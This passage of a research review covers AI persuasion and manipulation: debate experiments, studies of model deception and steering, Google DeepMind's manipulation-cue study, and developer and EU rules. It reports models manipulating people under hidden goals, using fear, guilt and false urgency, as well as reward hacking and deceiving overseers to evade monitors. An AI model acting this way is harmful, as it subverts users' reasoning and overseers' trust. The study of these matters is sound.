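If an adviser is right half the time, and persuades people in 90 per cent of cases when right and 50 per cent when wrong, people reach the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Training has more room to raise the second figure than the first. If it raises them to 95 and 75 per cent, people's accuracy falls to 60 per cent. If nobody could resist the adviser, accuracy would be 50 per cent, no better than chance. Khan and colleagues found that optimisation helped wrong advisers more than right ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may also shrink as AI gets more persuasive, because this advantage was smaller for their models than for their human advisers.

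In a debate, both sides become more persuasive together, so what matters is the gap between them. The researchers measured it with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If a model's rating is g points higher when it argues for the truth, it should beat a copy of itself arguing for the falsehood with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)).

This gives 64 per cent for a gap of 100 points and 76 per cent for a gap of 200. The gap grew as the models became more persuasive, presumably because a better debater is better at finding the passage that refutes its opponent. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

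This depended on a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Without it, the dishonest debater could have invented a different plot, and the judge would have had no way to find out. An opponent is therefore most useful when neither side can make up evidence.

Later experiments moved from stories to real subjects. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical developments. The table gives the share of people with the right answer before and after:

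| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49.3 per cent of people who started with the right answer still had it after an adviser argued for the wrong one. The second experiment makes debate look somewhat better than it was, because the people who read debates started with more wrong answers and so had more to correct. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant.

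Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but they also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which compares debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. It finds that debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its trainers wanted.

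These results are a good argument against treating persuasive skill as harmful in itself, since the same increase in skill led judges towards the truth in one arrangement and away from it in the other. Developers also have a reason to keep models able to argue for falsehoods, because a debate needs somebody to defend the wrong answer. The judge knows that one debater has that job, so the false case is a performance, like an actor's line. Fraud victims are like the judge with a lone adviser, but they usually don't know the adviser may be lying.

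### Does deceptive ability grow with general ability?

Deceiving people takes much the same understanding as writing a scheming character or debunking a conspiracy theory, so one might expect models to get better at deception as they become more capable in general.

The early evidence supports this. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could deceive in simple tests that Thilo Hagendorff published in 2024, but an older GPT-3 model could not, and nobody knows whether the difference came from size, more training data or newer training methods. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), researchers asked models of different sizes for deceptive arguments. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced one 66.5 per cent of the time, and a version with 14 billion did so 79.2 per cent of the time. The increase is modest for a model nine times as large, and some of it may reflect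 better instruction-following.

How often models deceive follows no such pattern. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used prompts that gave models no reason to deceive. Larger open models deceived somewhat less than small ones, but size explained only about a third of the variation. *DecepEval* (2026) tested models that were using tools or writing code, with and without inducements to deceive. More capable models were generally less susceptible to the inducements when using tools, but slightly more susceptible when coding. Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter as much as capability.

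*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned before answering. It suggests that this is because deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so a model that starts towards a deceptive answer is more easily diverted from it.

So with current methods, developers probably cannot build much more capable models that are unable to deceive, but they have a better chance of building ones that seldom do. The evidence on ability is only a correlation, and it does not rule out deliberately removing the skill from a capable model.

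### Attempts to take deception out

Some researchers have looked for the part of a model that produces deception. In one method, called steering, they find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes lies from honest answers, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Casey and colleagues used steering to stop an open model from deceiving other players in their game of rooms and bridges.

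Adding or subtracting a pattern that identifies lies does not always change whether a model lies. *Rift* (2026) reports a pattern that was good at identifying lies in several models. But subtracting it from a small Qwen model that was lying did not make the model tell the truth in any of eight cases. Adding it to an honest model did not produce plausible lies either. When asked about Mount Everest, the model answered "Snowfall".

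*Caught in the Act* suggests there may also be too many such patterns to remove one by one. The researchers deleted them repeatedly until a detector could no longer tell deceptive text from honest text. Small models needed few deletions, but larger ones contained tens or even hundreds of patterns related to deception. The experiment tested whether the detector still worked, not how the model behaved, so it is only indirect evidence of how hard it would be to remove a model's ability to deceive.

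The side effects are easiest to see in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), which measured both the honesty and the sales of a model playing a salesperson. Steering the model towards honesty reduced its sales, but it still sold more than an equally honest version that had only received different instructions.

Anyone who runs the model can switch the steering off, so the ability to deceive remains. To test removal, researchers would need to train that ability out of a capable model and check what else it lost, such as the ability to recognise a scam or explain what is misleading about the flag on the Moon.

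### The case for not building highly persuasive models

Since the ability is hard to remove afterwards, a developer might try not to create it. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes suggested not building "anything too competent at persuasion".

Barnes argues that persuasion is unusually easy to train. Conversations are short, and developers can easily measure their effect, at least roughly, by asking people what they think afterwards. With $100 million, a company could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Advertisers, governments and ideological groups would want the resulting model. Even a company that isn't trying to build a persuasive model might train on customers' approval and end up with one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms their mistaken beliefs.

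Barnes doubts that a short conversation with a stranger could change anyone's life, because people that easy to manipulate would have fared badly in human evolution. The greater danger comes from AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. These might have as much influence as an opinionated spouse, with the opinions chosen by whoever controls the system. They wouldn't need to convince anyone permanently, as long as users kept coming back before the effect wore off.

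At worst, ideologies that spread aggressively would almost never lose a follower. Society could split into groups that no longer listen to each other, or settle into a lasting dictatorship, and would lose much of its ability to notice and correct moral mistakes. Barnes rates this threat as perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard failures to control AI. He gives a 30 per cent chance that persuasive companions would be technically possible long enough before more general AI to matter, and calls such numbers "very made-up".

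The prediction about training has held up well, because Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model with far fewer conversations than Barnes's budget would buy. In their 2026 study, they withheld most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

The prediction about harm is harder to judge, and two replies from 2026 argue that laboratory results overstate the harm. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part. Participants in experiments are paid to sit through a political argument, whereas most people would close the window. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but not revolutionary, because AI makes the conversation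 cheaper without making voters easier to reach.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI persuades better than experts in experiments but notes that the experiments are artificial. A donation of a few pence, for example, may reveal little about larger gifts. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and shaping mass opinion. Linch rates current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, mainly because its visible effects on the world seem small.

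Some of Linch's own evidence counts against this. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users. They used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Ethics boards normally forbid such deception, so ordinary experiments may underestimate what an unscrupulous persuader could achieve. Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to detect, so the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it first appears.

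The replies are stronger against the fear that campaigns will soon use chatbots to change millions of votes than against Barnes's main worry. Getting people's attention is hard for a campaigner who has to start a conversation with a stranger, but much less so for a company whose assistant people already consult every day. Experiments with single conversations do not test what such an assistant could do over several years, and it is less reassuring that the effects fade quickly if people talk to the assistant again the next day.

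Barnes's advice to avoid building very persuasive systems is hard to follow because so much of their persuasiveness comes from knowing a lot and writing quickly. The same essay's suggestion not to train models on naive customer feedback is more practical, because a developer can stop rewarding a model for changing minds or pleasing customers without making it less knowledgeable. But others could still train an open model to persuade, as the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows.

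## Google DeepMind's attempt to measure manipulation apart from persuasion

Most of the experiments on training and debate measured how far people changed their minds, but gave less evidence about whether the models had reasoned with them or tricked them. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a study that tried to measure the two separately. It builds on the distinction El-Sayed and colleagues drew between harm in the process of persuasion, when the persuader subverts someone's reasoning, and harm in its outcome, when that person ends up with a worse belief or choice.

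The Google DeepMind researchers argue that manipulation always does harm through the process of persuading, that rational persuasion never does, and that either can lead to a harmful outcome. They recommend that developers focus on the process, partly because outcomes vary widely from person to person. A model that persuades its users to count calories may help most of them but harm one who is already underweight. The developer can't foresee every such case, but it can check whether the model used fear or shame.

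The company's summary blurs the distinction. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, defines beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Each definition combines a process with an outcome, which leaves out the mixed cases. A doctor who exaggerates the dangers of smoking may frighten a patient into quitting, which greatly benefits the patient. The car seller who mentions the new brakes uses a fact to get the buyer to act against her interest.

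### Eight cues, and a model to count them

To measure the process, the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in what the model wrote:

- appeals to guilt, which make someone feel that she has done wrong or is about to;
- appeals to fear, which exaggerate a real danger or invent one;
- othering and maligning, which divide people into "us" and "them" and blame the others unfairly;
- sowing doubt about someone's environment, such as the people around her or the news media;
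- sowing doubt about her own perception, for instance by making her distrust her memory;
- false promises of a reward;
- pressure to conform to what other people do or expect;
- false urgency or scarcity, like the car seller's rival who is coming at four.

They adapted their list of manipulative strategies from the mechanisms in El-Sayed and colleagues' earlier work, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. They left out threats, which the earlier list included.

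A second language model acted as judge, marking which cues each reply contained, and the researchers measured propensity as the share of replies with at least one cue. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but on a set made up largely of borderline cases it agreed with two lay raters only 57 per cent of the time. The experts' agreement score on these cases, where 0 is chance, was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with lay people. The judge can therefore recognise blatant manipulation, but there is hardly any agreed answer to check it against in subtler cases.

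The list of eight cues also leaves out outright deception, cherry-picked facts and flattery, which El-Sayed and colleagues had classed under other mechanisms. It would cover the car seller's invented rival, but not the false mileage or the remark about the brakes. A model that misled people only by paltering could score zero.

### Chatbots, cards and invented charities

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who each did one of three tasks. In the policy task, they rated their support for a proposal such as investing in high-speed rail in Britain or replacing farm subsidies in India. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose which of two food supplements they preferred, one that worked faster or more strongly or one that was gentler.

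The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first talked to a model instructed to covertly push them towards one side using the manipulative cues. The second talked to a model with the same kind of covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. The third read six cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.

Afterwards, everyone gave a second rating. Those who had started on the opposite side counted as changing their minds if they crossed the midpoint. Those who were neutral or already leaned the right way counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

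The researchers also tested whether people would act. Participants in the policy task could sign a petition and give some of their bonus payment to a campaign group. In the finance task, they could ask to see an adviser and stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. In the health task, they could ask for advice and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

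### More manipulation, but not much more influence

The model used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. These are the shares of participants who changed their beliefs or committed money, worked out from the study's counts:

| Task and result | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
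|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed their minds | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed their minds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed their minds | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
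| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The researchers made twelve comparisons between the two versions of the model, including on petitions and requests for advice. Only three showed a significant difference, one on strengthened views in finance and the others on both measures of belief in health. The rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the instructions made no detectable difference to whether anyone signed, paid or asked for advice. The researchers conclude that a model's propensity to manipulate does not reliably predict how effective its manipulation is, and that evaluators should test the two separately.

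This is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove manipulation but keep persuasion, because in policy and finance the model lost little influence by using far fewer cues. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference. The version told to manipulate had more influence on all six measures of belief. In policy, the share of people whose minds it changed was about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval, calculated from the counts, of roughly −2 to 10. A 10-point advantage would matter a great deal in a referendum.

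The two groups' experiences also overlapped. If a share r of replies contain a cue, and cues fall at random, the chance of meeting at least one in a conversation with n replies is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With five replies, this gives 84 per cent for the version told to manipulate and 37 per cent for the other. (Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.) The experiment therefore compared more manipulation with less, and had no group that talked to a model trying to persuade them without any manipulation.

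In health, the instruction to manipulate seems to have made a bigger difference partly because the version without it was dull. Participants found that version very repetitive and rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions. It did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The version told to use cues scored 3.2 for helpfulness, so the instruction may have worked partly by getting the model to say more.

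### A goal is enough to bring out some manipulation

The covert-goal version used manipulative cues although nobody had told it to. The researchers tested how often a model uses such cues when it isn't trying to persuade anyone, using simulated policy conversations in which another model played the participant. When they told the model only to help the simulated person reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a cue. The figure rose to 22.3 per cent when the model had a goal to pursue, and to 64.5 per cent when it was told to manipulate.

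The simulated rates are much higher than those with real people, perhaps because simulated participants respond differently, so the ratios matter more than the levels. Giving the model a side to argue for made manipulative cues about twelve times as common. El and Zou found a similar effect when they trained models to win over an audience, but here a change of instructions was enough. A developer who wants a persuasive model without the cues would have to suppress them deliberately. Still, when the model had a goal, more than three quarters of its replies in simulation and more than nine in ten with real people contained no manipulative cues, which suggests that it could usually argue its case without them.

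### Which cues went with success?

The researchers also checked whether people changed their beliefs more when the model used particular cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and sowing doubt were associated with more. If this holds up, counting all the cues together would hide the effects of the dangerous ones, because the clumsy ones would offset them. The pattern is psychologically plausible, since most people have learned to recognise a guilt trip, but someone who comes to distrust her newspaper loses a way of checking what the model tells her.

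This evidence is thin, however. The researchers tested eight cues against four outcomes and did not correct for running 32 tests. One or two would appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance alone. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a model might use fear when a participant is resisting, in which case fear would go with failure without causing it. The researchers counted cues only in the policy task because they had not validated the judge on conversations about money or health. King says only that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes and that the mechanisms need more research. A firmer answer would require randomly assigning people to a model that uses one particular cue.

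### Reasons and tricks get the same score

Suppose two people's support for high-speed rail rises from 40 to 75 out of 100 after they talk to a model. The model told one of them that a new line would take traffic off the motorway, and she found this a good reason. It told the other that only selfish people oppose the railway, and he didn't want to be one of them. Both count as having changed their minds, and both add equally to the model's "manipulative efficacy". The cue count can distinguish the two conversations, but it can't show that the insult changed the man's mind, since the model probably gave him some good reasons as well.

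Comparing the chatbot with cards does not solve this problem. A chatbot can answer questions and give far more information than six cards can, and this might explain much of its advantage, as it seems to in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. A completely honest chatbot would probably have beaten the cards too, and it would have looked like an effective manipulator on this measure.

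Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. By their definition, the covert-goal version's whole conversation was manipulative because its goal was hidden, whatever the judge found in the individual replies. On this view, the study compared two manipulators and had no honest persuader. Participants evidently did not realise what either version was doing. In policy and finance, they leaned towards agreeing that the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, with average ratings between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5.

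The study measured movement in the direction the researchers had assigned, not whether the outcome was harmful. Such movement is harmful only if the direction is bad for the person. Reasonable people disagree about high-speed rail, and someone who moves money into a steadier fund may be better off. The supplements were fictional, with a balanced set of advantages and drawbacks.

### Why health came last

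The researchers report that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. King concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another, so developers should test each high-stakes area separately. The advice is sensible, but the ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. After talking to the model told to manipulate, 59 per cent of eligible participants strengthened their view in health, compared with 49 per cent in finance. Health ranks lower because almost as many participants, 58 per cent, strengthened their view there after reading the cards without any AI, compared with only 17 per cent in finance.

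The health cards were not neutral, because they presented invented reviews as the opinions of a focus group, including enthusiastic accounts of falling asleep within minutes. The finance cards gave analysts' arguments for and against each fund. Made-up testimonials are a common advertising trick, so in health the researchers may have compared one kind of manipulation with another. The raw percentages also don't give a fair ranking, because dividing money between funds is a different task from rating a supplement.

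Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to commit to some action but less likely to strengthen their views. Effects on beliefs and actions also diverged in the political petition experiment.

The invented stakes limit all these results. A participant who gives up part of a small bonus may be less careful, or less interested, than she would be with her savings. King acknowledges that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, though Google DeepMind uses these tests to help judge whether its models have reached a risk threshold for manipulation.

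### A smaller experiment with better and worse choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, come closer to measuring harm in the outcome. They gave 233 people three imagined situations, either financial (such as choosing a product) or emotional (such as handling a conflict). Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. In the emotional situations, the bad options included blaming oneself and withdrawing from the problem. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again.

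The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three agents. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a bad option. The third had the same sort of goal, plus a set of established psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency.

In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3 per cent with the agent given only a hidden goal, and 41.5 per cent with the agent also given tactics. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent and roughly a third with the neutral one. The manipulative agents also made people less likely to switch to the good option. In the financial situations, participants switched to it in 31.7 per cent of cases with the neutral agent and about 5 per cent with either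 manipulative agent.

Both studies found that people are easier to steer about money than in the other areas tested, and that telling a model to use manipulative tactics adds little if it already has a hidden goal. Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives are enough to do harm. But their experiment was too small to show that the tactics are useless. It had about 39 people per group making three decisions each, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. When measured by how far people's ratings moved, the tactics seemed to help the model somewhat in financial situations and hinder it in emotional ones.

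The agent not given special tactics may have used some anyway, as Google DeepMind's covert-goal version did. If so, similar results for the two agents would not mean that tactics don't matter. Google DeepMind's researchers handled this better by counting cues in both versions.

When Sabour and colleagues let their agent choose its tactics, it favoured pleasant ones. In emotional situations, 45.8 per cent of its replies used "pleasure induction", which means making the person feel good, and only 5.1 per cent used guilt. Google DeepMind's eight cues are mostly unpleasant ones, so its judge would have missed much of what this agent did. A count of those cues can fall because a model has stopped manipulating people or because it has switched to more pleasant tactics.

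Few participants noticed the manipulation, and between 76 and 87 per cent found the manipulative agents helpful, compared with 87 to 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. But the tactics made people more suspicious in the financial situations, where 28.9 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent used them, compared with 13.2 per cent when it had only the hidden goal and none when it was neutral. A company that wanted to steer its customers quietly might do better to give its model a hidden goal and leave the tactics out. Training a model to avoid guilt trips and false urgency would do little to stop such a company, but requiring the company to disclose whose interests the model serves might.

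### A test that could separate the two

Neither experiment included a model that openly argued for one option using only relevant reasons. Researchers could add such a model and vary whether the option it recommends is the better one. Good reasons should persuade a much larger share of people when the recommended option is better than when it is worse. Pressure and flattery work much the same way for either option, so they should increase the share won over to the worse option at least as much as the share won over to the better one.

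Suppose an honest persuader has g = 60 per cent and b = 30 per cent, and adding manipulative tactics raises these to 65 and 55. Average efficacy rises from 45 to 60 per cent, but the gap between g and b shrinks from 30 points to 10, because most of the extra success comes from persuading people to choose badly. The quiz with cash rewards in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* already has half of this design, since the same model argued for both right and wrong answers.

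A shrinking gap would not prove that the model had bypassed anyone's reasoning, because a convincing false statistic would also shrink the gap for a person who reasoned well. Researchers would still have to check the model's claims and read the conversations to find out which had happened.

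## How developers, the EU and researchers classify the ability

The risk threshold behind Google DeepMind's manipulation tests classifies what a model can do. Other rules classify how people use a model, how it affects them, or the research that produced it. The same chatbot can therefore be acceptable under one kind of rule and illegal under another.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the beta version of its framework for severe risks, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. By then its recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a rating one level higher could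 have blocked a release.

The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls these "dual-use categories", so a place on the list doesn't mean that the company considers an ability mainly harmful. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

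- plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can show how close a model is to enabling that harm;
- severe: the harm would be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could put it right.

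OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria but does not say which ones it fails. It most likely fails on severity. If AI-run fraud cost each victim $2,000, it would take 100 million victims to do $200 billion of damage, and the losses would come one at a time, giving banks and police a chance to respond. Persuasion might well pass the "net new" test, because the test considers cost and AI can personalise a phishing email for about three cents. Elections are harder to judge, because the result of a manipulated national election would be hard to undo, but the path from a chatbot to thousands of deaths would be long and difficult to trace.

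OpenAI now handles persuasion mainly through rules about use. It prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It also helps steer C2PA, a body that sets technical standards for recording where media came from, and has supported state bills on the same subject. Such records can help expose a faked video, but they would do little about a manipulative chatbot conversation when the user already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

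OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a danger in its own right, but still considers it a possible step towards other dangers. Its framework lists abilities that the company studies but does not yet track. One is a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards through sabotage or by deceiving OpenAI. Another, long-range autonomy, covers trickery such as phishing when a model needs it to carry out an attack.

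### Google DeepMind's threshold

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if its manipulative capabilities enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must also be reasonably likely to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

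If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly. It also recommends protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It recommends the same level of protection as for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, but no higher, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

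The threshold is mostly about effects. Only the word "manipulative" reflects the advice of Google DeepMind's own researchers to focus on the process. A model that talked millions of people out of conspiracy theories would change beliefs systematically and substantially but would stay below the threshold, mainly because it did no severe harm.

Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the framework's critical thresholds, according to its November 2025 model card. A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assessed a model for harmful manipulation, with independent external testing. The report's tests of safeguards against misuse cover cyber attacks and CBRN weapons but not manipulation. The framework requires safeguards only for thresholds a model has reached, so this omission is consistent with the model having stayed below the manipulation threshold but does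 not prove it.

Anthropic's scaling policy, the counterpart of these two frameworks, has focused on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research. In the 2024 version, Anthropic mentioned highly persuasive models as a possible risk but made no commitment because it considered the ability too poorly understood. Anthropic relies more on rules for the model's conduct. Under its constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. This rule resembles the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but it limits Claude's behavior rather than its abilities.

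### Test before release or monitor afterwards?

OpenAI has a good argument for relying on monitoring. The damage from an influence campaign depends on how many accounts it runs, whom it reaches and whether anyone listens, and a test on paid participants measures none of this. A company that runs its own service can watch for thousands of accounts pushing the same story. It is also unclear what a developer should do if a model fails the test. Much of the models' persuasive advantage comes from knowledge and speed, which no developer would want to remove. OpenAI notes in its framework that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

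But if a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use. Even on the developer's own service, successful covert persuasion may leave few signs. The British experiments showed that persuasiveness depends heavily on the last stages of training, so a developer that doesn't test for it may also miss a sudden increase. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

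thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the criteria themselves, arguing that a developer who defends only against harms it can describe in detail will miss others. The post calls persuasion one of the best things about the first framework and says that similar frameworks at other labs also lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, gave Fortune a milder reading, in which OpenAI may now regard persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

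OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to make release depend on a persuasion score, since nobody yet knows what score would be dangerous. Measuring persuasion is still worthwhile, because a large company can afford it and the results would help the people who monitor misuse know what to look for.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act does not ban the ability to deceive or persuade. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Paragraph 1(a) has three elements, and a practice must meet all of them:

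- Technique: the AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Distortion: the aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
- Harm: the decision causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

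Paragraph 1(b) replaces the first element with the exploitation of a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, so it requires no deceptive or manipulative technique. It still requires the distortion and the significant harm.

The Act's preamble adds that the rule can apply even if nobody intended the harm, and that common and lawful advertising does not break it in itself. Ordinary persuasion can therefore be lawful, even when it works extremely well.

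Consider a dealer who uses a chatbot to sell used cars and rewards it for every sale. Four of its conversations might come out like this:

| What the chatbot does | Technique or vulnerability | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a true service report and argues well for the car | No | No | No | No |
| Invents a rival buyer, so the customer hurries and overpays by €300 | Deceptive technique | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
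| Invents a rival buyer, so she skips the inspection and buys a car with dangerous brakes | Deceptive technique | Yes | Yes | Yes, under (a) |
| Learns that she is deep in debt and pushes her into a loan she cannot repay | Economic situation | Yes | Yes | Yes, under (b) |

The chatbot has the same abilities in every row. In the second and third rows it tells the same lie, and only the result differs. The lie in the second row may be illegal, because EU consumer law forbids many false sales claims, but Article 5 probably doesn't prohibit it. A regulator might argue, though, that small losses to thousands of customers add up to significant harm to a group.

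A customer may also be harmed without any breach. If the chatbot gives her only accurate and relevant reasons, and she buys a car that she later regrets, the harm may be real, but the first element is missing.

Paltering about the new brakes is probably a deceptive technique, since people can deceive with true statements. It's less clear what "purposefully" means if nobody told the chatbot to invent rivals and it learned to do so because this sold cars. The dealer could say it had no such purpose. A regulator could reply that the chatbot selected the trick for its effect on buyers, and that the Act covers effects as well as aims.

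The second element may be the hardest to prove, because it depends on what the customer would otherwise have done. In Google DeepMind's finance task, 65 per cent of eligible people changed their minds when the model was instructed to use manipulative cues, compared with 62 per cent when it had only a covert goal. If the instructions never stopped anyone from changing their mind, they made the difference for about 3 in every 65 people who did. A transcript would show that the chatbot had used a manipulative cue, but not that the customer would have decided differently without it.

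The same elements leave out most of the legitimate uses. A poker program bluffs, but its opponents expect this and can still make an informed decision. An employer's phishing test uses a deceptive technique, but clicking the link normally does no significant harm.

The Act also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Starace and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act doesn't cover systems developed solely to study deceptive stimuli. A laboratory can therefore build a chatbot for such research even if selling it would be illegal.

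### The Code of Practice brings manipulation back

Article 5 applies to AI systems and the people who sell or use them. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, which helps them show that they comply with other parts of the Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, CBRN threats, cyber attacks and loss of control. A sample safety policy from METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on the code and uses the same four categories.

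The code describes the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code gives more weight to the scale of the effect than to the technique, so unlike Article 5, it can cover a model that only makes persuasive arguments, if someone could use it to distort what a whole population believes.

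Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, so each has to consider manipulation regardless of its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet its legal duties, which restores harmful manipulation as a risk category. It sets three capability tiers for every other category but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also says that the Preparedness Framework, which omits persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

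The new document does grade a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it, as part of loss of control. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow scenarios that strongly prompt it to. A model in the next tier can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree less than they appeared to in 2025, because both call their work on manipulation exploratory. Google DeepMind has a threshold that it may revise, while OpenAI has a category without one.

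### Levels for research on deception

The research exemption leaves open how laboratories should handle the deceptive systems they are free to build. Starace and colleagues propose four Deception Research Levels, modelled on biosafety levels. Researchers score a project from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- ethical principles: how many of five principles (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability) misuse could violate;
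- severity: how bad the harm could be;
- reversibility: how hard it would be to undo;
- scale: how many people it could affect;
- vulnerability: how far it would fall on people who are less able to protect themselves.

The project's level is the highest of the five scores, not the average. These are four of the eight examples:

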